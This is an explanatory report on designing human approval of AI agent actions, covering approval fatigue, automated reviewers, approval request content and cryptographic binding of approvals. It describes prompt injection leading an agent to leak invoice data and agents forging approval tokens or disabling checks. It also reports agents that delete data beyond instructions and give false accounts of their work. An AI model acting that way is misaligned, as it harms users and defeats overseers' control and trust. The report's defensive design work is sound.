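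People who tire of approval prompts also turn them off. Anthropic found that 62% of users had turned off all prompts at some point or had clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with prompts off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging people's files and found that weak user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80, the user had set the agent to approve everything automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not make clear what the command would do.

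If reviewers tire, sending them fewer requests can stop more dangerous actions. Turan simulated a reviewer who is perfectly reliable for the first 25 requests and then loses two percentage points of reliability with each further one, down to a floor of 20%. When the system sent every action to this reviewer, 57% of the dangerous ones got through, compared with 42% when it sent 64% of the actions. Turan assumed the fatigue and did not measure it, so the exact optimum means little. *Approve What, Exactly?* tested several policies with a similar assumption and found that fewer prompts help only if the remaining ones cover the dangerous actions.

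Long before agents, browsers warned about faulty security certificates so often that most people ignored the warnings. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, say that over 90% of users clicked through, although the study they cite is about alarms in security operations centres. Some people argued for dropping the warnings, but compliance improved after researchers simplified the language, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice the default. Phone permissions have caused similar problems. Yan cites a 2012 Android study that found people overlook or misunderstand what apps ask for, and Michael and Roesner cite research in which users who felt overwhelmed by prompts granted too much.

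People who approve actions need practice as well as attention. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation: the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it fails. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies this to agents and recommends rotating approvers, teaching them to notice fatigue, and having them keep doing some of the work themselves. At the lamp shop, a supervisor who still handles a few complaints a week will know what a normal refund looks like.

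### Ways to ask less, and what each gives up

A sandbox is an isolated area in which programs can reach only the files and network addresses on a list. The agent can work freely inside it and needs approval only to go outside. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's own use. A sandbox has to restrict both files and the network. Without network limits, a hijacked agent could send out any secrets it can read, and without file limits, it could tamper with files outside the sandbox and break out.

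OpenAI sorts network addresses for its own coding agent much as the table above sorts actions. It allows expected addresses, blocks unwanted ones, and requires approval for unfamiliar ones. A sandbox requires setup work for each new capability. It is also little help to the lamp shop, because a refund has to take effect outside the sandbox.

One click on "Always allow" can give an agent broad permissions. Anthropic found that 43% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had rules that let the agent run any program in a language such as Python, which is nearly the same as letting it run anything. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to get rid of prompts, and only 3 of 16 read prompts carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue or pressure to deliver, so a product should not treat them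 as a sign of trust in the agent.

Such grants can also be hard to withdraw. Michael and Roesner found no way to revoke access to a folder from inside the Claude Cowork app, and old sessions kept the access when the user reopened them. *Options, Not Clicks* proposes narrower grants, such as permission to send email only to addresses at one company. When offered such options, participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often. Users who grant broad permission may still pay attention to what the agent does. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupted the agent more often.

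People can also set rules before the agent starts. Another 35 of Yan's participants chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action. They saw an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, but they blocked about 20 percentage points fewer of the actions that went beyond the task. This was mainly because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the unwanted actions that came up. Users had not asked for any of the actions that read private data, so "never" would not have blocked any part of the task, but 23 of the 35 chose "ask" for that kind of action.

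In Yan's study, participants approved 24 of the 56 unwanted actions that they had earlier said the assistant should never take and that a rule later sent back for approval. This shows that "ask" is not a safe default for an undecided owner. The owner should therefore decide first which actions belong in the "never" group, while no request is waiting for an answer. The result does not prove that the rules made people more lenient, because these participants saw only the requests that their own rules had produced.

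With plan approval, the person makes one decision about a sequence of steps, usually while already thinking about the task. The 39% rejection rate suggests that people read plans, though some of those rejections were probably about the quality of the work rather than danger. But the agent may do something the plan left out. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do. At the lamp shop, a supervisor might approve a plan to "resolve the outstanding complaints" even though they would refuse one of the refunds it involves.

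The owner can also hand most requests to an automated reviewer. In Claude Code's auto mode, harmless actions such as reading files skip the reviewer, and so do edits inside the project folder. The reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results its tools return. Anthropic left out the explanations so that the agent could not talk the reviewer into a bad decision, and the results so that hostile text in a web page would not reach it. A fast first check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower one rechecks what the first blocked. If the reviewer blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

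In the 1,053-person study, auto mode blocked 89% of the planted commands, including 800 that testers had approved. Testers stopped 6 that auto mode allowed, and 110 got past both. Adding the testers' review to auto mode would therefore have raised the share of commands blocked only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

Auto mode's miss rate depends on the test. Anthropic reported in March that it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone too far, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary calls. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, then tested it on synthetic attacks. Anthropic strengthened it in response, and its miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. Anthropic cautions that this figure does not apply to ordinary use. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) found a miss rate of 81.0% on an early version, using tasks they had deliberately made ambiguous about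 what the user had authorised. A shop whose staff give the agent vague instructions should expect a miss rate above 7%.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) introduced a similar reviewer in April for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Sessions that use it stop for a person about 200 times less often than sessions with manual approval, and it approves around 99% of the actions it reviews. An approval rate that high would look like rubber-stamping in a person, which is another reason not to read too much into the 97% for Claude Code's users. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer changes who answers a request but not the sandbox's limits.

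### Can an automated reviewer replace the approver?

Anthropic considers auto mode suitable for most work. It made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and in October it announced that it would do the same in most Claude apps. From Claude Code version 2.1.283, interactive terminal and VS Code sessions start in auto mode by default on every plan. Anthropic still makes an exception for high-stakes infrastructure, where it said in March that auto mode was no "drop-in replacement for careful human review".

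Anthropic also has evidence from real use. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged in May and June, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than an experiment because users chose their own mode. Some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work, which would raise the rate of harm in those sessions regardless of the quality of the approvals.

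Wang and colleagues argue that human judgement is indispensable. Requests are often vague, and some decisions depend on facts the user never wrote down, which no model can recover, however capable. A reviewer model can also fall for the same hostile text as the agent. A rule a person states directly is more reliable than a model's guess at what that person wants. They add that industry agrees, since as of April 2026 none of the 21 products they surveyed relied on a model to infer whether an action matched the user's intent.

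The argument from industry practice is weaker now that a reviewer that does roughly this is the default in Claude Code. Anthropic has also partly answered the point about hostile text by keeping tool results away from the reviewer. But its own analysis supports the argument about unwritten facts. In most of the misses it examined, the reviewer recognised the danger but wrongly took something the user had said as consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) has not agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

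The tester study can't settle this disagreement. It measured whether people stay alert enough to notice a command that anyone with the right training should refuse, and a model has a clear advantage there because it doesn't tire. Wang and colleagues discuss cases where the approver knows something that is not in the record. At the lamp shop, for example, a supervisor might know from a phone call that the lamp works after all. The testers had no such knowledge because the project was not theirs.

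Wang and colleagues also call today's approval process broken. They propose that models filter out clear cases and draft rules for people to edit, while a person keeps the final say.

Willison agrees that an automated reviewer is better than asking people to click "OK" every few steps, but he puts more weight on the 11% of planted commands that auto mode would have let through. He wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's results, and doubts that any reviewer could catch a malicious software package whose installation looks like a routine step. He prefers to run agents without access to data or tools that could do harm. Anthropic also argues for limiting what an agent can reach, because any defence based on probabilities will sometimes fail.

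An owner can use an automated reviewer and still choose which actions need a person's approval and which are blocked. In Claude Code, deny rules apply in every mode, and no mode automatically approves a tool that has an explicit "ask" rule. The shop could leave routine work to the reviewer, require a person's approval for refunds of £300, and block the agent from creating payment keys.

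## What the approval request must show

If the lamp shop's owner requires approval for a £300 refund, the supervisor has to judge the refund from what the harness shows on the screen, which is usually a short description of the next action and two buttons.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* linked 31 of its 290 reports to uninformative requests. It gives an example in which a user asked Codex to replace the word "hello" in one file. Codex asked for permission to run a dense shell script that checked whether the file existed, made the replacement and searched for the result. The user could have judged the request in a second or two if it had shown the file's full path and the line before and after the change. The 290 reports are public posts from February 2024 to March 2026, most of them GitHub issues. People post when something has gone wrong, so the reports show how requests fail but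 not how often.

A readable request can also mislead. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the external auditor "summary totals only". The agent reads a vendor's note that contains a prompt injection, and it copies the raw invoice rows into report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The user permits the tool and has approved the recipient, and the file name is ordinary, but the transfer breaks the user's restriction because the file contains the raw rows.

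A cumulative violation, as Hossain and colleagues call it, is one that an approver can recognise only by relating the action to earlier steps. A local violation, such as a payment to a banned recipient, is visible in the call itself.

### What to include, and what goes wrong without it

The approver needs to see the exact operation and its arguments, with any shorthand written out. In one of the 290 reports, an agent tried to delete a file named "~". The shell, which runs typed commands, expands that character to the path of the user's home folder, so the command deleted the home folder. An approver who sees "remove stray file" will allow this, and so will many who see the command. Most would refuse if the request showed the folder's full path. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) tells users to check whether a command's target is specific or depends on a broad wildcard. The harness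 can do much of this check by listing what the wildcard matches.

The request should name the target in terms the approver recognises. A supervisor who sees "order 10482" may well refund the intact lamp, because nothing links that number to the complaint. The customer's two lamps are identical, so the request needs the delivery date as well as the customer and the item. The name should also show whether the system is live or a test copy, since people delete test data without much thought. Wang and colleagues mention a July 2025 incident in which Replit's agent deleted a production database, and trace it to a configuration that let the agent write to live systems during development work.

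The request should show amounts of money in ordinary units. Some payment services take amounts in pence, so the raw call for a £48 refund contains 4800, and a hurried approver could allow 48000 without noticing the extra zero. For a bulk action, the request should show the number of records affected. An approver who sees only "Delete customers inactive since 2023" may not know that this matches 41,000 of the shop's 43,000 customers. The harness can usually get that number from a read-only search before it asks for approval.

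The request should show the user's original instruction word for word. Several of the 290 reports describe agents that deleted files the user had asked them to archive or rename. If the request shows only the agent's paraphrase, such as "delete 214 files to finish the clean-up", the approver has no reason to refuse. If it also shows "archive last year's invoices", the approver can see the mismatch. The original wording matters even more when the approver didn't give the task and has never seen the instruction. It also helps software detect violations. Hossain and colleagues built a program that looks for cumulative violations, and it caught 69 of 80 when it could compare each action with the user's restrictions. Without that comparison, it caught 30 and raised three times as many false alarms.

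When earlier steps change the significance of the action awaiting approval, the request should state the combined consequence. In the invoice case, it can state in one sentence that the attachment contains raw invoice rows, which the auditor would receive. A £90 refund looks acceptable by itself, but the supervisor may reconsider on learning that it is the third this week on a £280 order.

The request must show whether anyone can undo the action, and until when, because that affects how much care the decision deserves. Without that information, an approver may allow a deletion assuming a backup exists, or hold up harmless work for an hour. Among the cases in the 290-report collection with a clear outcome, 40% of the losses were at least partly permanent, 29% took substantial effort to repair, and 31% were easy to reverse. An action may also be only partly reversible. The shop can restore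 a customer record that the agent deleted, but it can't take back an email that the agent sent to the customer in the same step.

The approver should also see what may have prompted the action, including any text from outside. Otherwise the approver will assume that a colleague asked for it, when it may have come from a line in a stranger's email. The harness can't identify which text led the model to request the action, but it has a record of everything the model read. It can show, for example, that the agent has opened 38 invoices and a note from a vendor since the user's instruction.

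The request must also show whose permissions the action uses. Suppose a support worker who may refund up to £100 asks the agent for a £300 refund, and the agent's key can refund any order. If the request shows only the worker's name, the supervisor may assume the worker could have made the refund without the agent. If it also shows the key's name and the worker's limit, the supervisor can see that they are being asked to authorize a refund the worker could not make alone.

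People tend to assume that no warning means no problem, so a request should list what nobody has checked. For example, "Not checked: whether the customer has sent the lamp back" shows the supervisor what to check. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw a coding agent. They ran tests and inspected outputs but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot.

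Finally, the request should state what will happen if the approver refuses or doesn't answer. An approver who fears that refusing will ruin a night's work may allow something doubtful, and one who assumes silence means "no" may leave a request unanswered that the harness then approves. The request should also offer more options than yes and no. *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* notes that refusing with a comment that proposes a safer alternative is often the fastest way forward. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends separating the refusal of one action from the refusal of a whole approach. For example, an agent should keep working on a complaint if a supervisor refuses the refund because the amount is wrong, but it shouldn't request a different amount if the refusal was because the customer is a known fraudster.

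### The same file transfer, requested twice

Here are two requests for the invoice transfer. The names and figures are invented, apart from the file name and the user's restriction.

| | Poor request | Good request |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action | Share the report | Email one attachment, report.csv |
| Target | Auditor | Dana Whitlock at Harcourt Audit, an outside firm; real email, not a test |
| Amount | Not shown | 212 invoice rows from 38 suppliers |
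| User's instruction | "As requested" | "Reconcile the supplier invoices and send the auditor summary totals only." |
| Combined consequence | Not shown | The agent copied raw invoice rows into report.csv at 14:02. This email would give those rows to the auditor. |
| Undo | Not shown | Not possible after sending |
| What came before | Not shown | Since the instruction, the agent has read 38 invoices and one note from a vendor (outside text) |
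| Permissions | Not shown | Your mailbox |
| Not checked | Not shown | Whether the rows include bank details |
| If you refuse or don't answer | Not shown | Nothing goes out, and the agent reports the task as unfinished. The request lapses at 17:00. |
| Agent's comment | "Everything is ready! This is the last step needed to complete your task on time." | "The auditor needs figures to close the quarter. I am unsure whether these rows count as summary totals." |
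| Choices | Allow, Cancel | Send, Don't send, Ask for a different file |

Both requests are accurate, and a careful approver could allow the poor one. The good one shows the restriction and the consequence close together so the approver can compare them. It doesn't label the transfer a violation, because the approver may know that the auditor phoned that morning and asked for the full rows.

### Facts from the records, reasons from the agent

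Nearly everything in the right-hand column should come from the harness's or the service's own records, because an agent's description of its work is unreliable in the cases that matter most. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined how agents reacted after causing harm. Where the reaction was clear, agents carried on as if nothing had happened in 68% of cases, recognised the harm and apologised in 21%, and gave a false account in 11%, for example by inventing test results. One agent erased a file and immediately reported that no problems had occurred.

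Readers can miss small errors in the same way. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes a study in which 12 employees of a large technology firm used an agent that operates a web browser. One participant, who was ordering a pizza with side dishes, read in the agent's log that three items had gone into the shopping cart and believed it, but the cart held only two.

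At the lamp shop, the harness and the payment service together already hold nearly all the facts that an approval request needs, including the name of the key and whether the account is live. If the harness runs a fixed set of checks before each refund, it can also list any that it skipped or that failed.

The combined consequence is harder to extract from records. Hossain and colleagues' program records each call the agent makes, with its arguments and effects, and never uses the agent's account of them. It also tracks where every file came from. When the agent makes a new file from existing ones, the new file's record includes the origins of all of them, and the program assumes that the new file may contain anything they contain. This assumption is sometimes wrong, since a file of totals contains none of the raw rows, but it ensures that the program keeps track of sensitive data when the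 agent copies it.

Hossain and colleagues tested the program on 120 scripted actions that broke a user's restrictions and 120 harmless ones. It flagged 107 of the harmful actions, missed seven, and reported too little evidence to judge the other six. It also flagged five harmless actions. When they removed the links between files, it caught 48 of the 80 cumulative violations instead of 69, and when part of the activity record was missing, it caught 51. A harness that sees only some of the agent's activity will therefore produce incomplete consequence statements, and the request should show what is missing in terms an approver can act on, such as "origin of this file unknown".

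The agent's own words are still useful because the records rarely contain a reason for the action. One practitioner in *Let the Agent Do It?* asks agents why they want to delete something before deciding whether to allow it. The agent's comment should be short and plain, and include any doubts. The agent should not press for approval by inventing urgency, assuring the approver that everything is fine, or pointing out how much work a refusal would waste. If there is a real deadline, the harness can show it with the other facts.

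A plausible explanation can persuade people even without pressure. In Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' second study, 12 people judged whether an agent had answered a question correctly, using one of three kinds of summary. They recognised wrong answers 39% of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, 52% with a short account linked to evidence, and 65% with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. The questions differed between the three summaries, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that approvers should see the outcome before the explanation of how the agent reached it.

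The harness can enforce much of this. It can give the agent one plain-text field with a length limit, label it as the agent's comment and place it below the facts. The agent's text should never appear in the same style as the harness's own fields, or an approver won't be able to tell the harness's records from the agent's claims.

### Four interfaces compared

Hossain and colleagues also ran the most direct test so far of how much a request's contents matter. They recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four interfaces. After two practice rounds, each person decided whether to approve 12 actions, for 960 decisions in total. The actions involved email and calendar work, cloud documents and purchasing. Half broke the user's restrictions and the rest were legitimate.

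The conventional interface showed a short description of the action. The second added the exact arguments. The third also showed the user's original authorisation and a complete chronological log of the agent's steps. The fourth, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, contained the same facts as the log but arranged them around the consequence of the pending action.

The interface repeats the user's request, in the user's own words, at the top of the screen. It shows the exact tool, file and recipient as the recorder captured them, and requires a new check if any of these change after the review. It combines the pending action and the relevant history into one statement of the effect, directly above the buttons. It links every claim to the events behind it, which the approver can open, and marks any missing evidence. In the invoice example, the log already had an entry for the selection of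 the raw rows. The new interface connected that entry to the creation of report.csv and the request to send it.

| | Description only | Exact arguments | Full log | Consequence first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsafe actions approved | 55.0% | 43.3% | 32.5% | 24.2% |
| Legitimate actions approved | 91.7% | 90.0% | 87.5% | 85.8% |
| Comprehension questions answered correctly | 57.1% | 67.9% | 76.7% | 81.7% |
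| Median time per decision | 16.3 s | 23.4 s | 38.6 s | 33.2 s |
| Reported workload (higher is harder) | 27.3 | 31.6 | 44.3 | 43.0 |

The first row is the unsafe approval rate, the share of actions that the approver should have refused but allowed. Most of the improvement came from giving approvers the facts at all. The rate fell by 22.5 points from the bare description to the full log. Showing only the exact arguments left the rate at 43.3%, which makes sense because two thirds of the violations were cumulative and so were not visible in the arguments.

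The gain from organising the same facts better is less certain. People approved 39 of 120 unsafe actions with the log and 29 of 120 with the consequence-first interface. Because each person made 12 decisions and the scenarios recurred, Hossain and colleagues used a statistical model that allows for differences between people and scenarios. They estimated that the consequence-first interface lowered the rate of unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from a 19.7-point reduction to a 3.8-point increase. The interface probably helps, but with 20 people in each group, the difference could be due to chance. The evidence that it saves about five seconds per decision compared with the log is slightly stronger, because the interval for that estimate just excludes zero.

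The new interface was no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such actions with each. For example, an agent might copy raw rows into a working sheet, build a report from the sheet and then pack the report into an archive. If the request has only a single sentence about the archive's origin, the approver has to accept the chain without checking it. Hossain and colleagues suggest showing a small diagram of the files' history or a step-by-step derivation in these cases, but they have not tested either.

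Their volunteers also saw only correct consequence statements. A confident but wrong statement could be worse than none, and the team says this should be studied next.

Better requests take a shop's approvers longer to review and lead to some mistaken refusals. In the earlier example, one in a hundred £200 payments is wrong. Moving from a bare description to the consequence-first interface raises the share of wrong actions that the approver catches from 45% to about 76%, which saves roughly 62p more per request. The extra 17 seconds cost about 7p at £15 an hour. Approvers also refuse nearly six more legitimate payments in every hundred, so the better request pays for itself as long as a mistaken refusal costs less than about £9.50 to sort out. It easily costs less than that if the approver can ask a question instead of ending the task. This estimate favours the better request, though, because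 half the actions in the study were unsafe, and people who see one bad request in a hundred will probably be less alert.

### Does anyone read the detail?

People may not read a request that contains ten kinds of information. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 47.7% of the practitioners surveyed said they read permission requests carefully. A third skim them, about a third check the file that the request names, and a quarter concentrate on the command or title. These are self-reports, so people probably take less care than the figures suggest. *From Delegation to Action Approval* surveyed 203 developers, some of whom carefully review most or all of the code their agents write. Of these careful reviewers, 61% often approved at least one type of agent action without a close look, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance.

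Telling people about the dangers doesn't help much either, and general warnings can even backfire. In the same survey, developers who had heard of security or privacy problems with agents were more likely to approve actions without close review (70% against 43%). The reason may be that they use agents more, although the gap remained after an adjustment for that. In *Are You Sure?* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026), 303 people did everyday and professional tasks with agents that an attacker had secretly compromised. With a single notice at the start, 8.6% realized that something was wrong and 2.7% could identify it. An alert that interrupted them at the suspicious output raised those figures to 25.0% and 17.2%. But people who missed the problem often trusted the agent more afterward, because they took the alerts as a sign of a well-made system. The paper's text and tables give different group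 sizes, so the percentages may not be exact.

The benefit of the interruption depended on how easy it was to check the agent's output. The share of people who noticed a problem rose from 6.3% to 40% when the task was writing a cover letter, and from 9.8% to 50% when it was answering a question with a web search. It rose only from 7.9% to 15% for booking travel, which required comparing several options. People tend to use information only when they can check it quickly. This fits earlier research, cited by Hossain and colleagues, in which explanations made people rely too much on an AI unless the explanations also made its output easier to verify.

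An interface that makes an agent's work easier to check can also make people more confident when they accept a wrong answer. In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built an interface with a checklist of requirements, a list of the agent's assumptions, and links from each item to the evidence. Twelve new participants used both this interface and a plain record of the agent's steps. They took about 230 seconds to spot a wrong answer with the interface and 271 with the plain record. Their overall accuracy was 77% with the interface and 73% with the plain record, a negligible difference in so small a study. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the interface and 3.6 with the plain record.

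The row of green ticks probably contributed. The researchers had marked each requirement according to the agent's own account, so when the agent mistakenly reported a requirement as met, the approver saw a tick that looked like confirmation. An approval request should show a tick only where the harness or the service has made the check, and should not make anything else look verified.

The objection is therefore right about long records but weaker against short facts. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers made better decisions with more information, but they had agreed to review requests for twenty minutes and had no other work waiting. A supervisor with a queue of customers will read less. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) summarises interviews in which 17 developers described their oversight as spot-checking rather than full review. Designers should plan for spot-checking, because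 approvers who look only at the title and the named file will miss any danger that doesn't appear there.

This favours a short first screen in a fixed order, with the log, the full arguments and the evidence one click away. Showing the state before and after a change may also help. *From Delegation to Action Approval* found that developers who inspect changes line by line were less likely to approve four types of action without scrutiny, including destructive commands and access to secret files, though careful people may simply be more likely to do both the inspecting and the scrutinising. A harness should keep the "not checked" line on the first screen even when it is empty, because if the line is missing, an approver can't tell whether everything was checked.

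For the £300 chandelier refund, the first screen could show the amount, the customer and item, the worker's instruction, and a note that the refund can't be reversed. Below these would be the line "No earlier refund on this order. Not checked: photo of the damage", followed by the agent's comment and the buttons. The supervisor can read this in about ten seconds, and the unchecked photo is an obvious thing to ask about.

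## Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

The supervisor looks at a photo of the broken chandelier and approves the £300 refund at 10:15. The harness must send the payment processor that refund and no other, and a carelessly built harness can fail in several ways. If it only adds the word "approved" to the text the model reads, the model has to write the refund call again and may write it differently. If it keeps the pending call in a file or in the user's browser, somebody can edit it there. If the supervisor answers after lunch, a colleague may have refunded the order by hand in the meantime. If the harness records only that "refunds are approved", the agent's next refund can go through on the same approval.

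### The procedure

Binding ties an approval to one exact action, so the approval cannot authorise a different one. The harness, or a separate program that the developer runs alongside it, does this in seven steps.

1. Freeze the action. Write out the complete call, with the service, the account, the operation, every argument and any default value the tool would fill in, and save it where the agent cannot change it.
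2. Build the approval request from the saved copy, and not from the model's description of the call.
3. Record who approved the action, when they did so, and when the approval expires.
4. Compute a keyed code over the saved call and those details.
5. When the call is about to run, compute the code again from what is actually going out, and refuse the call if the two codes differ.
6. Mark the approval as used, so that it works only once.
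7. If the action has changed since the approval, or a fact behind the decision has, discard the approval and ask again.

Freezing a call's arguments doesn't always determine what the call will do. In the earlier invoice example, the call emails report.csv to the auditor. If the agent rewrites report.csv after the approval, the arguments stay the same but the auditor gets a different file. The harness should therefore save a copy of the file being approved and send that copy. For the same reason, it should replace a wildcard with the list of matching files, and "the latest invoice" with an invoice number.

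The harness must also save the same action in the same form every time. If it writes the amount as "300.00" at approval and "300" at execution, the codes won't match and a harmless refund will fail. *From Intent to Execution Grant* (Wu, Zhang and Wang, 2026) requires the action to be in one standard form, with every detail filled in, before anyone approves or rejects it.

The record in step 3 remains useful after the refund. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* recommends logging the reviewer's identity, the decision, and the times of the request and the answer. Those times can expose careless reviews, since a supervisor who answers thirty requests in two seconds each isn't reading them. The engineer Crosley (2026), in *AI Agent Approval Prompts Are Not Authorization*, would also log the rule that triggered the request, the evidence shown, and the result after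 execution.

### How a keyed code catches a change

A keyed code is a short string that a program calculates from a text and a secret key. The same text and key always give the same code, but changing the text changes the code, and nobody can work out the right code without the key.

As a simplified example, suppose the lamp shop's checking program multiplies the order number by 2,203 and the amount in pence by 5,081, adds the results, and takes the remainder after dividing by 9,973. The two multipliers are its secret key. For order 11207 and £300 (30,000 pence), the sum is 177,119,021 and the remainder is 8,514. The program stores 8,514 with the supervisor's approval.

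An hour later, a refund call for the same order arrives with an extra zero in the amount, making it 300,000 pence. The program repeats the arithmetic and gets 2,607 instead of 8,514, so it refuses the call. It doesn't need to work out which argument changed or why.

The toy is too weak for real use. It has only 9,973 possible codes, so a lucky guess is possible, and anyone who saw two or three approved refunds with their codes could solve for the multipliers. Real systems usually use HMAC-SHA256, which has 2^256 possible codes and is designed so that seeing many examples doesn't reveal the key.

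Without a key, the code would be an ordinary fingerprint of the text, which anyone can calculate. It would reveal accidental changes, but an agent that could change the amount could also calculate a matching fingerprint and replace the old one.

The AI SDK, a toolkit for adding agents to web applications, has an optional version of this check. AI SDK's *Tool Approvals* page explains that the server usually keeps no record of the conversation and rebuilds it each turn from the messages that the user's browser sends. So a browser could send a made-up approval. If the developer sets a secret key, the server signs each approval request, and the signature covers the tool's name, the call's ID and the arguments. According to AI SDK's *AI_InvalidToolApprovalSignatureError* page, the server then rejects approvals with a missing or wrong signature before the tool runs. Replacing the key while an approval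 is pending causes the same error, unless the old key stays valid for a while.

The AI SDK's server also reapplies the approval rules when the run continues, and a denial under those rules overrides a valid signature. If the lamp shop's owner bans refunds at noon, a refund approved at 11:45 that hasn't run yet is blocked.

The choice of fields in an approval token matters as much as how the token is computed. *Approval Laundering* (Wang, 2026) describes a keyed approval token for coding agents that covers seven fields: the person, the agent, the session, the tool, a fingerprint of the arguments, the scope of the permission and the expiry time. Wang's first version left out the agent and the session, so it couldn't distinguish the main agent from a subagent, a helper that the main agent starts. The subagent could therefore have used the main agent's approval.

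### Expiry, single use and changed facts

An approval is based on the facts when it is given, but those facts may change before the action runs. An expiry time limits that gap. Salfeld-Nebgen concedes in *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (2026) that this leaves the risk "bounded, not eliminated". For example, after someone approves a refund, a colleague could issue it by hand before a fifteen-minute approval expires. For facts that can change suddenly, Salfeld-Nebgen recommends a very short window or a second check immediately before the action.

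At the shop, the harness can save the order record's version number with the approval and, just before sending the refund, check that the number hasn't changed. The developer has to choose which changes to the record should cancel the approval. If every change does, correcting a postcode will send the supervisor a second request for the same refund, and needless requests make supervisors less attentive.

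A long wait for approval is less dangerous than a long delay between approval and action. Cloudflare's *Human-in-the-loop patterns* describes workflows that can wait months for an approval, though its sample code stops waiting after seven days. A wait that long is acceptable if the program looks up the facts again once the answer arrives.

Single use is hard to enforce, because software retries. If the network times out after the harness sends a refund, the harness sends it again. Two copies of the checking program may also look up the approval at the same instant, both find it unused, and both let the refund through. To prevent this, the database has to look up the approval and mark it as used in one indivisible step. Wu and colleagues, who work at a security company in Chengdu, tested this with a single-use permit for a simulated bank transfer. In each of 100 trials, they made 32 simultaneous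 attempts to use one permit, and exactly one succeeded. Their permit store ran in the memory of a single test program, so the result shows that the design works but is little evidence of how it would perform on busy systems spread over many machines.

The program should mark the approval as used before it sends the call. If it crashes between the two steps, the refund may not have happened, and somebody has to check the processor's record and perhaps ask the supervisor again. If the program sent the call first, a crash could lead it to pay the customer twice.

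### Where to do the check

None of this helps if the agent can tamper with the checking program or get its key. In the persistence study described earlier, agents got past a missing release approval by forging the token or switching off the check. Wang's prototype has a similar weakness because it keeps its key in a file that the agent's user account can read, and its guard covers shell commands and web requests but not the agent's file-reading tool. Wang has not tested whether an agent would look for the key. The key, the list of used approvals and the checking program should be kept under an account the agent can't use, preferably on another machine.

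A small shop can do this with one short program that holds the payment key and is the only route to the payment processor. The agent sends the program a refund call and an approval reference, and the program runs the checks and makes the refund itself.

Salfeld-Nebgen's design extends this to evidence from several sources. The agent can't carry out the high-risk action itself. It declares what it wants to do, and a central hub gives it a random ID and a list of the evidence required. The agent collects signed statements from independent services, each containing that ID and an expiry time, and returns them to the hub. In the paper's example, a software release needs statements from the testing, code review and security scanning services. The hub allows the release only if the tests pass and cover at least 80% of the code, two reviewers have approved, no review comments are unresolved, and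 the scan found no serious weaknesses. The agent can't forge the statements because it has none of the signing keys.

The services in this design use digital signatures, which the signer creates with a private key and everyone else can check with a public one. A payment processor could therefore verify a shop's approvals without being able to forge them. With keyed codes, the processor could also create approvals, because checking a code takes the same secret as creating one.

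Often the simplest way to do this is to have the supervisor confirm the action in the service itself. The agent creates the refund as pending, and the supervisor logs in to the processor's own website to confirm it. The processor then holds the frozen copy, and nothing the agent sends afterwards can alter it. Email already works this way when an agent saves a draft and a person presses "Send" in their own mail program. GitHub, where developers store and review code, can require a colleague's approval before a change joins the main version, and can withdraw that approval if somebody adds to the change afterwards.

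Software that controls the approver's screen can show a false request. To guard against this, the service, or another program the agent can't write to, can display the action from the frozen copy, for example in an app on the approver's own phone. Wang describes a browser system that draws the confirmation in the browser's own frame, outside the area a web page can alter, and compares the recipient and amount again when the action goes out.

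### The payment-law rule

Since September 2019, Article 5 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2018/389 has required a form of binding for online payments, which banks call dynamic linking. The payer must see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code produced when they confirm must be valid only for that amount and payee. The payment provider must also protect the amount, the payee and the information on the payer's screen from tampering at every stage. For a batch of payments, one code can cover the total and the named payees.

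The regulation has exemptions, much like the shop's list of actions that don't need approval. Providers may skip the authentication for payments of up to €30, with a limit on how many can be made in a row, and for payments to payees on a list the payer has confirmed.

A designer can copy the rule but should add fields. Amount and payee are enough when nothing else about a payment matters. They don't distinguish the two refunds for the customer who bought identical lamps in separate orders, because both are £48 to the same card, so a refund approval has to cover the order number too.

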